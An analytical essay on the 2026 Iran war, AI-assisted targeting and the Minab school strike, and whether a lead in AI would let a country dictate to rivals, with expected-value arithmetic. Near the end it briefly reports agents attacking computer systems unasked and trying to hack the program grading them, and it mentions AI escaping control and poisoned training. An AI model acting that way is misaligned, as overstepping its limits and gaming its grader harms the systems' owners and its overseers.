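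### Maven and the school at Minab

American forces chose targets in Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how it combines data from many sources, identifies the most important targets and helps select weapons for them. Maven is much the same as the "system of systems" that Admiral William Owens described in the 1990s. It included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. American forces had reportedly also used Claude in the capture of Maduro, according to The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*.

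The system let American and Israeli forces strike quickly. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted", but Iran was still fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

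One of the targets on the first day of the war was a girls' elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. Other counts are 168 or higher.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes what officials told Bloomberg about the Pentagon's investigation. For years, satellite images had shown a playground, sports markings, and walls and entrances that separated the school from the base. Some analysts had noticed, but nobody corrected the main database, which still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. The investigators also blamed hurried targeting and heavy reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026)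 also cites cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The Pentagon had not released the findings by late November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* warns that people tend to blame AI even without evidence that anyone used it, and says outdated intelligence was the likely cause at Minab.

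Palantir's denial and the investigators' reported findings can both be true. The false entry in the database was a human error, and software that passed it on correctly would not have malfunctioned. But speed can still make such errors deadlier. If a force attacks *N* targets, a fraction *e* of the records are wrong, and reviewers catch a fraction *c* of the wrong ones, the expected number of mistaken strikes is

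*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose that 1 percent of records are wrong. With 13,000 targets and reviewers who catch nine errors in ten, 13 mistaken strikes remain. If the reviewers have less time and catch only half, 65 remain. Faster targeting raises the number of targets (*N*) and, unless the military adds reviewers, probably lowers the share of errors they catch (*c*). Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor when he said the biggest risk lay in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

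In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defense analyst John Arquilla reports that air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals in the following weeks. He argues that strategic air power, meaning bombing intended to win a war by itself, "failed yet again" even with the help of AI. He is right about the political result, since the bombing neither brought down the government nor made it accept American terms. But the bombing did succeed in destroying things, and AI helped American forces find and hit targets much faster. Predicting how much punishment Iran's rulers would endure was still as hard as it had been with Slobodan Milosevic in 1999.

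### Whether success bred overconfidence

Toft blames the miscalculation on "overconfidence bred by recent success". The operation in Venezuela had seemed to confirm that force brings quick, easy results, and she writes that "clean victories are dangerous teachers". Leaders judge the next operation by the latest one, which psychologists call availability bias. They also assume that an opponent weighs costs and benefits as they would.

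On this account, officials should have asked what a government does when it believes its survival is at stake. In June 2025 Iran's rulers could end the fighting and keep power, so they had good reason to hold back. In February 2026 the attackers killed the supreme leader and invited Iranians to take over the government. The rulers then had much less to lose by closing the strait and attacking American bases, Israeli cities and Arab capitals. Toft argues that Iran's rulers had also watched Ukraine use cheap drones against a stronger Russia. Toft also argues that the United States, which had helped pay for Ukraine's defense, failed to consider that others might copy Ukraine's approach.

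Wright's remark about oil prices is good evidence for Toft's account, because he cited the previous war as his reason for not worrying about the next one. Trump's forecast also fits her account. But the administration's internal documents are not public, and historians disagree widely about the motives for the Iraq war even though they have the memos. Some officials may have foreseen the closing of the strait and thought the risk worth taking.

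Toft's other examples include the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. These also complicate the argument, because neither followed an operation as clean as the one in Venezuela and both took place when the world had two superpowers. Overconfidence is therefore not limited to unipolar powers, though a state with great military superiority may be more prone to it because it can win more small wars in a row.

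### Gains, and the case for using force well

The administration and its supporters point to what the bombing destroyed. Within days American aircraft had largely neutralized Iran's air defenses and reduced its ability to launch missiles. The attack also killed Ali Khamenei, who had ruled Iran since 1989. Trump said that the two allies had "wiped every single force in Iran out". That was false, since Iranian forces were still hitting ships and bases nine months later, but a government short of money and under blockade will struggle to repair the damage. The United States also kept some oil moving through the strait despite Iran's attacks.

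*A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) concluded in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. It was published by The Intercept, a consistent critic of American wars, and its verdict of complete failure gives too little weight to the weapons Iran lost. However, destroying weapons does not necessarily remove a threat, which also depends on what the survivors want and what they have learned.

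Rosemary Kelanic, who directs the Middle East program at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors restraint, argues that the war made the threat worse. The best evidence for her argument is the Strait of Hormuz. Before February 2026 Iran had often threatened to close it, but ships passed freely, and nobody knew whether Iran could keep it closed against the American navy. The war showed that it could do so for months. The White House had listed an open strait among America's lasting interests in the region, and on that point the United States was worse off in December than before it attacked.

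The effect on Iran's nuclear ambitions is harder to judge. Bombing can set a program back by years, but Iran's new leaders have seen their country attacked twice in nine months when it had no bomb. If Nuno Monteiro's reasoning is right, they want a bomb more than their predecessors did, though they have fewer means of building it. The outcome will depend partly on how well inspectors or spies can see what Iran is doing.

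Kori Schake, a defense scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, made a case in 2026 for using force well. Someone who holds that position can accept nearly every criticism of how Trump fought this war and still think the United States should keep the means to fight. Competent planners would have prepared to protect shipping before the first strike, and might have limited their aims so that Iran's rulers had a reason to stop. Kosovo supports this argument, because the allies' demands there were limited and Milosevic could accept them and stay in office. But restraint advocates can repeat Benjamin Friedman's reply to the defenders of deep engagement, that a strategy has to account for presidents who use force badly. The Trump administration had written that intervention must clear a high bar three months before it started this war.

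### Whether Iran repeats Iraq

The wars in Iraq and Iran began with similar mistakes. The Taliban fell quickly in 2001, and officials expected the same of Iraq. In 2026, Venezuela and the twelve-day war led officials to expect a quick victory over Iran. American forces won the opening battles of both wars about as fast as their leaders had promised, but the leaders had prepared poorly for what the enemy or the population would do next. They were poorly prepared to keep order in Iraq after its government fell, and to reopen the Strait of Hormuz while Iran's government survived.

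Unlike in Iraq, the United States has not occupied the country, which has kept the American cost to tens of billions of dollars and avoided a long ground war. Trump's officials had rightly learned from Iraq not to occupy and rebuild a hostile country. They seem to have been less interested in another lesson from that war, that confident forecasts about how foreigners will respond to force deserve suspicion even when no occupation is planned.

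The Gulf War of 1991 is in some ways a closer precedent. George H. W. Bush also stopped short of the enemy's capital, hoped that others would remove its ruler, and then had to contain him indefinitely. But once contained, Saddam Hussein could do little harm to the world economy, whereas Iran can harm it every day that the strait stays closed. The United States was able to leave Iraq in 2011 by withdrawing its soldiers, but even if it stopped bombing Iran and lifted the blockade, ships would still need Iran's agreement to pass through the strait.

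American primacy was also less secure in 2026 than in 2003. China had become much stronger, and Trump had conceded in his strategy that the United States could not hold up the whole world order. This did not prevent the attack, because neither China nor Russia was willing to fight for Iran. The United States was still free to choose war in the Persian Gulf, much as it had been in 2003. A rival's growing power may therefore restrict where the United States starts wars long before it makes American leaders more cautious in general.

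## Whether the lesson holds for a country that leads in AI

In 1990 Charles Krauthammer argued that the United States was so far ahead of other countries that it could set the terms of world politics. Some American officials, executives and researchers now expect the country that leads in AI to gain an even larger advantage, but they disagree about how it should use that advantage. America's record since 1991 can guide that choice only if a lead in AI would work like the lead the United States had after the Cold War.

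### Proposals for using a lead

The Trump administration made dominance its official aim in July 2025, when the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* described "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. In his preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The measures were mostly commercial. The administration wanted to cut regulation, build data centers, sell American AI to allies and keep advanced chips from adversaries. Four months later, its National Security Strategy rejected "global domination". The two positions are compatible, since a country can supply much of the world's technology without governing the people who use it. But Trump still saw a contest with a single winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his proclamation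 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already gone much further. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its owner complete dominance over countries without it. Others call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all others combined.

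His model is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. By his figures it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expects billions of automated researchers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, the same technological distance takes much less time to open up:

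20 to 30 years / 10 = 2 to 3 years.

He therefore thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in a 2024 essay. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his hope that democracies could "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". He later set out the terms in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep authority over its own affairs, and any country that met the standards could join. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, calls the 2024 version fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

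In 2026 Amodei put more weight on slowing down. In September he proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits on the pace of progress agreed among democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still opposed a pause and wanted Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping US export controls. His coalition would rely on attraction and economic pressure instead of conquest, but its founding members would write the rules.

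Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would act before any state could win the race to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state racing for superintelligence may lose control of the AI, or may keep control and use it against everyone else. Other states have cause to fear both outcomes. They can secretly corrupt a model's training, attack data centers through computer networks, or bomb them. The three authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

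### The size of the American lead

American companies still had the strongest AI models in the fall of 2026, but published comparisons showed a narrow lead over China. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum 2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent on Arena, down from 17 percent in 2023. Arena is a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers from unnamed models, and it converts their votes into chess-style ratings. If the top model is rated about 1,500, a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, and people would prefer its answer to the Chinese model's about 56 percent of the time.

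Elbaum published those figures in June. In September, Amodei wrote that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. If American companies gained more from this than Chinese ones did, the gap at the end of the year was wider than 2.7 percent, though the lead was probably still months rather than years.

America's lead over China was much larger in AI resources than in model performance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts American AI computing infrastructure at about ten times China's. Private investment in American AI was $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times China's $9.3 billion. Yet these advantages had not produced a lasting gap in what the models could do. By contrast, decades of heavy spending on weapons research had given the American military weapons that nobody else had.

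Computing power matters even when two countries have equally good models, because it limits how many copies each can run. Amodei imagines a data center with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the chips would have 10 million geniuses in total.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which kind of lead in AI matters. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it attack systems the other can't defend or repair. By that test, neither the Arena ratings nor the number of data centers shows that the United States was close to a decisive strategic advantage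 in 2026.

### Bargaining or dictating

Suppose, though, that a country does get far ahead and has to decide how to treat its main rival. It can offer a bargain in which the rival accepts limits on dangerous AI, keeps its government and shares in the benefits. Or it can dictate terms and enforce them. For illustration, let the bargain be worth 60 to the leader, successful dictation 100, and failed dictation minus 100. If dictation succeeds with probability *p*, it beats the bargain when

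100 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*) > 60,

which means that *p* has to be above 80 percent.

A leader might think this bar is easy to clear, because its armed forces are almost certain to win. But dictation works only if the leader wins the war and then also controls what the defeated country does. With a 95 percent chance of military victory and a 40 percent chance of political control after it, the chance of success is

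0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38,

and the expected value is

100 × 0.38 − 100 × 0.62 = −24.

Dictating is 84 points worse than the bargain. Better weapons would hardly help, since even certain victory would raise the value of dictating only to minus 20. With a 95 percent chance of victory, the leader would need an 84 percent chance of political control for dictating to be the better choice.

The obvious objection is that the rival might break the bargain. Aschenbrenner thinks any early arms control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead within months. Suppose the rival keeps the bargain with probability *h*, and otherwise cheats and wins, which costs the leader 100. The bargain is then worth

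60 × *h* − 100 × (1 − *h*) = 160 × *h* − 100.

This falls to minus 24 when *h* is 47.5 percent. With a 38 percent chance of political control, dictating is better only if the bargain is more likely to collapse than to hold. But if the chance of political control were 70 percent, dictating would be worth 33, and the bargain would have to hold at least 83 percent of the time to match it. A leading country that distrusts agreements and expects to control a defeated rival can therefore conclude that it should dictate without making an arithmetic error. The Bush administration reasoned much like this about Iraq and was far too confident about political control.

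### Where Iraq is a fair warning

Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison supports the 95 percent in this example but has no bearing on the 40 percent, because his figures are about the fighting. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after the war. Amodei's comparison is also limited to the fighting. He writes that a country facing a rival three years ahead in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. The Marines would win the battle, but they would then have to govern the swordsmen's villages or leave.

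A defender of Aschenbrenner can answer that the leader would not need to govern anybody. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a narrower use of a decisive advantage, in which the leader stops all other AI programs by threat or attack. This is a smaller task than building a democracy in Iraq, and the leader could withdraw after destroying the data centers. It would still have to prevent its rivals from rebuilding them, which would require knowing for many years where their chips were and how they were being used. The United States tried something similar with Iraq's weapons after 1991. By 2003 the weapons no longer existed, but the United States was still so unsure of this that it invaded to remove them.

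Easy victories could mislead the leader in AI just as they misled the planners of 2003. For example, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with some 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies intercepted "99%", as a more recent case of what superior technology can do. To succeed in that attack, Iran had to get missiles through a prepared defense at known targets. Two years later it needed only to make shipowners afraid of one narrow channel, and it succeeded against the same two opponents. The interceptions were poor evidence of Iran's general ability to do harm because they came from a different kind of fighting.

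Two people with long experience of American military power drew similar conclusions from the Iran war. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes about military AI, argued that people should not be surprised when weaker countries such as Iran and Ukraine frustrate stronger ones, according to CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank where he works. William McRaven, the retired admiral who oversaw the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, also discussed Iran, Ukraine and technological change in an October 2026 interview. Small Wars Journal's *A Warrior's View of Why War Fails* (2026) summarizes his central warning: excessive confidence in military power can lead policymakers to damaging strategic failure. His warning applies to military power of every kind, and AI could easily become a new source of that confidence.

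Countries that have no say are also likely to resist a country that leads in AI, perhaps more strongly than they resisted the United States in the 1990s. The major powers did not arm against the United States then, partly because it did not threaten their existence. A country that seemed about to gain a decisive strategic advantage would threaten the survival of every government outside its alliance.

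Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so rival governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. One side may also have secretly hacked the other. Both could then enter a war expecting to win. Bauschard points out that a large American lead, which Amodei sees as a safety margin, could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report saying that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to AI as capable as humans.

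Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that fear of sabotage would deter everyone from racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that relying on this is dangerous because sabotage can escalate into war. They add that if companies learned to protect their projects against hackers and spies, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would make the standoff much less stable. This objection is persuasive because the protection Aschenbrenner wants for American laboratories would remove rivals' mildest ways of stopping them.

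### What AI could do for an occupier

The strongest reason to doubt the lesson of Iraq is that AI could supply much of what the occupiers lacked. They had about a third of the troops recommended under the common benchmark, and few of those troops spoke Arabic or could tell the men who planted bombs from their neighbors.

AI could make up for some of these shortages. It can translate, and it could read intercepted messages, reconstruct the army payroll that the occupation authority lacked, or trace everyone who passed a street corner before an explosion. Aschenbrenner expects that a dictator with superintelligence could police a country with millions of robots, find dissenters with near-perfect lie detection, and never fear that soldiers would refuse an order. He is warning about dictators ruling their own countries, but a foreign occupier could use the same technology.

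If such tools raised the chance of political control from 40 to 90 percent, dictating would succeed 85.5 percent of the time and be worth 71, more than the bargain's 60. The example's result therefore depends on whether AI would help an occupier control people as much as it would help an army win battles.

Better information would not have settled who would rule Iraq. Surveillance might have caught more bombers, but it would not have made the new government legitimate. However, a ruler who can catch every opponent may not need legitimacy. Amodei fears this, and warns that AI could make repression deeper and perhaps permanent. He also wants the coalition he proposes to admit only countries that reject such repression. A coalition that kept to this rule would give up the methods most likely to let it dictate to others successfully.

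People under occupation would also have some AI, unless the occupier could take away every capable computer. The Iran war offers little evidence here, since American forces did not occupy the country and the AI they used fell well short of the superintelligence Aschenbrenner describes.

### Nuclear deterrence

In its wars since 1991, the United States has tried to impose its will on Iraq, Serbia, Afghanistan and Iran. None of them had nuclear weapons, so we can't infer from these wars how an attempt to dictate to a nuclear-armed rival would go.

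Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make it possible to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the same possibilities seriously. They distinguish between a superweapon that would give a country wide military dominance but leave nuclear deterrence intact and a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at that country's mercy.

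Other scholars doubt that anyone could gain a decisive advantage. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that rivals could adopt countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a decisive advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a level the attacker could accept, which is technically very demanding.

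Some arithmetic shows how demanding it is. Suppose a rival has 500 warheads, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the interception rate in Aschenbrenner's example. On average,

500 × 0.01 = 5

warheads would still reach their targets. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none gets through is

0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.7 percent.

The attacker would need a 99.86 percent chance of stopping each one to have even odds of stopping them all, and a 99.99 percent chance to be 95 percent confident of it. It would have to succeed on the first attempt, with defenses it could never test against the real attack.

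Superintelligent engineers might reach such figures. But a government would have to believe the estimate before acting on it, and the estimate would come from the same kind of confident forecast that failed in Iraq and Iran. Deterrence can also become less stable even while the weapons still work. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state fearing a first strike, even without good reason, may be quicker to launch its own missiles in a crisis.

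### A lead that grows or disappears

The American lead of the 1990s changed slowly because other countries needed decades to develop comparable weapons. A lead in AI might grow or shrink much faster.

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that a country or company becomes a hegemon if its power starts to sustain its own growth before threatened rivals can recognize the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all expanded faster at first than their enemies could coordinate. Each failed after its expansion slowed, which gave even unlikely partners like the United States and the Soviet Union time to combine. A reader of the essay adds that copies of one AI could probably work together much better than people can, so a large organization of them might avoid the inefficiency that usually limits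 big organizations.

At the ordinary pace of progress, a rival six months behind is six months behind in technology. If AI made progress ten times as fast, the same six months would amount to

0.5 × 10 = 5 years

of technology at the ordinary pace. In the two years it might take to negotiate an alliance, the leader would make twenty years' worth of progress. Skeptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite, Fearon and Scharre among them, reply that even brilliant designs have to go through procurement and production before an army can use them. If factories take as long as they do now, the leader would have five years' worth of better designs and few weapons built from them. The followers would also catch up once the leader's progress slowed.

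A country could also lose its lead in AI if others copy its models. Elbaum describes distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. The developer needs only the stronger model's answers, so anyone who can use a public model can try this. In 2023, Stanford researchers used distillation to teach an existing model to follow instructions for about $600. Elbaum thinks distillation is a major reason that the American lead has narrowed despite controls on chip exports. He proposes that the Pentagon get new models before the public does, which would give it a head start but no lasting lead.

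Theft would be even faster. Aschenbrenner thinks that China could steal the finished American models or the key ideas behind them, which an expert could explain in an hour. He wrote in 2024 that poor security made it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories. A spy could not have stolen the American lead in aircraft carriers, because a country also needs shipyards, trained crews and billions of dollars to use the plans. A stolen AI model also needs chips to run on, and the United States has far more of them than China.

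If both sides expect the lead to be short, war could become more or less likely. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up has less reason to attack, since it needs to feel safe only until then. But the leader may feel pressure to use its advantage before losing it. Krauthammer expected American preeminence to last for decades, yet the Bush administration did not think it could wait a few more months for weapons inspectors.

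### Promises from a country that no longer needs to keep them

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal once its victory is certain, rather than conquer them. They would accept safety rules and limits on dangerous weapons, and America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and guarantee "noninterference in their affairs". He expects them to agree because they would know they could not win.

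A rival too weak to refuse the deal would also be too weak to enforce it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A country's promise is credible when it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Countries now keep many promises because they value their reputation and their trade, but a country that could dominate everyone else might hardly notice losing either. G. John Ikenberry argued that the United States made its power acceptable after 1945 by binding itself to institutions. That worked while its allies still had something the United States needed.

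Patell and Guest also describe a type shift problem, meaning that a country's intentions can change. American history gives rivals good reason to worry about this. Dick Cheney changed his mind about going to Baghdad, and the Trump administration attacked Iran three months after it promised restraint. Even if a Chinese leader trusted an American president completely, he couldn't know who would be president when the United States gained the advantage, or how having it would change that person's intentions.

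Partial reassurance might still be enough to prevent a war, as Patell and Guest argue, because a rival is unlikely to be certain of the worst. It has to judge whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose it puts these probabilities at 50, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming that the ones before it hold. The danger is then

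0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10.

If the rival values its survival at 1,000, its expected loss is 100, and a preventive attack that was sure to work but would lose it 75 would look worthwhile. If the United States persuaded it that the last figure was only 20 percent, the expected loss would fall to 50, and the attack would no longer make sense, even though the rival still didn't fully trust the United States.

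Words alone would probably not achieve this. Patell and Guest look for "foreclosure guarantees," actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten others' survival later. They discuss, for example, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models and using hardware that would keep AI from acquiring certain capabilities. They acknowledge that some of their stronger options depend on technology that does not yet exist.

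Another complication is that private companies own the leading models in the United States, and a president has less control over what they build than over what the army does. Foreign governments may see little difference between a company's technology and the state's. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as part of American state power. A company's announcement could therefore alarm China even if the American government had no plans to use the technology.

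### Using the lead to impose safety rules

So far the leader's aims have resembled those of the United States after 1991. But a country that leads in advanced AI might lose control of the source of its own power, a danger that unipolarity did not involve. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligent AI that escaped human control could itself end up dominating every state. Amodei sees a warning in a recent incident in which, by his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minor, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

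A country that leads in AI has a better reason to dictate to others than the United States had in Iraq, because one careless developer could endanger everybody and a voluntary agreement does not bind a country that refuses to sign it. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". He thinks American companies with only a two-month lead over China would rush ahead with no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let them spend six months checking that their systems were under control and still be ahead. According to Bauschard, Amodei similarly argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows.

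A country has good reason to keep a lead in AI large enough to let it be careful. But racing to build that lead may remove the safety it was meant to provide, because each side's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and they fear that an American race could provoke it to do so. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, when he discusses China, that AI will obey whichever government builds it first.

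Enforcing rules on other countries is a separate step, and it faces the same problem of political control as dictating to them in any other way. Aschenbrenner's precedent is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the system with its military power. The United States did make that offer, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came almost twenty years after it lost its nuclear monopoly, and the Soviet Union helped to write the treaty. Washington and Moscow agreed on rules that served them both and persuaded most other countries to accept them. The treaty is therefore better evidence that rivals can agree on rules than that one country can impose them.

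Krauthammer's 1990 "Weapon State" policy, which backed export controls with force, is closer to what Aschenbrenner has in mind. In Iraq, that policy ended in the 2003 invasion. In Iran, the United States has bombed the nuclear program twice without settling whether the country will build a bomb. Inspections and negotiated limits worked better in both countries while they lasted.

Washington had taken only small steps toward a bargain on AI by the fall of 2026. The White House agreed with China in September to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026) and instead announced a voluntary accord among six American technology companies. American rules for American companies would make a later bargain easier, because other governments are unlikely to accept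 limits that the leading country has not accepted itself.

### The atomic monopoly

For four years the United States had a military advantage closer to the one that people who write about AI describe. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union's test in August 1949.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby draws a warning from America's unipolar years. He argues that atomic bombs have been dropped on people only when one country had a monopoly, and that using them became too dangerous once others had them. He therefore suggests that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilizing. The evidence for this is thin. The United States dropped both bombs in August 1945, at the end of a world war, and then kept its monopoly for four more years without using another.

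The nuclear monopoly also did not let Washington dictate to Moscow. The Soviet Union imposed communist governments across Eastern Europe during those years, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal. The bomb could destroy cities but was of little use for deciding who governed Poland or Czechoslovakia. The United States also had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in a war.

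Washington also tried to bargain, offering in 1946 to give up its bombs to an international authority, but only after a system of inspection and control was working. The Soviet government wanted the Americans to disarm first. Neither side trusted the other enough to go first, and the talks failed. The United States offered restraint from a position of strength, much as Aschenbrenner proposes, but its main rival preferred to build its own bomb. Spies inside the American program helped it do so sooner.

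Some people wanted to use America's nuclear monopoly before it ended. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that Bertrand Russell, the usually pacifist philosopher, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The argument was that a Soviet bomb would make a far worse war likely later. The Soviet Union got the bomb, and that war has not happened, although Aschenbrenner can fairly say that luck played a large part.

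A lead in AI could grow by itself in a way the American atomic monopoly did not, because an atomic bomb could not help anyone design a better bomb. Superintelligence, as Hendrycks and his co-authors describe it, would speed up every later military invention. The United States could not turn its monopoly into control over the Soviet Union in four years, but a country with AI that kept improving itself might overcome the same military obstacles in that time.
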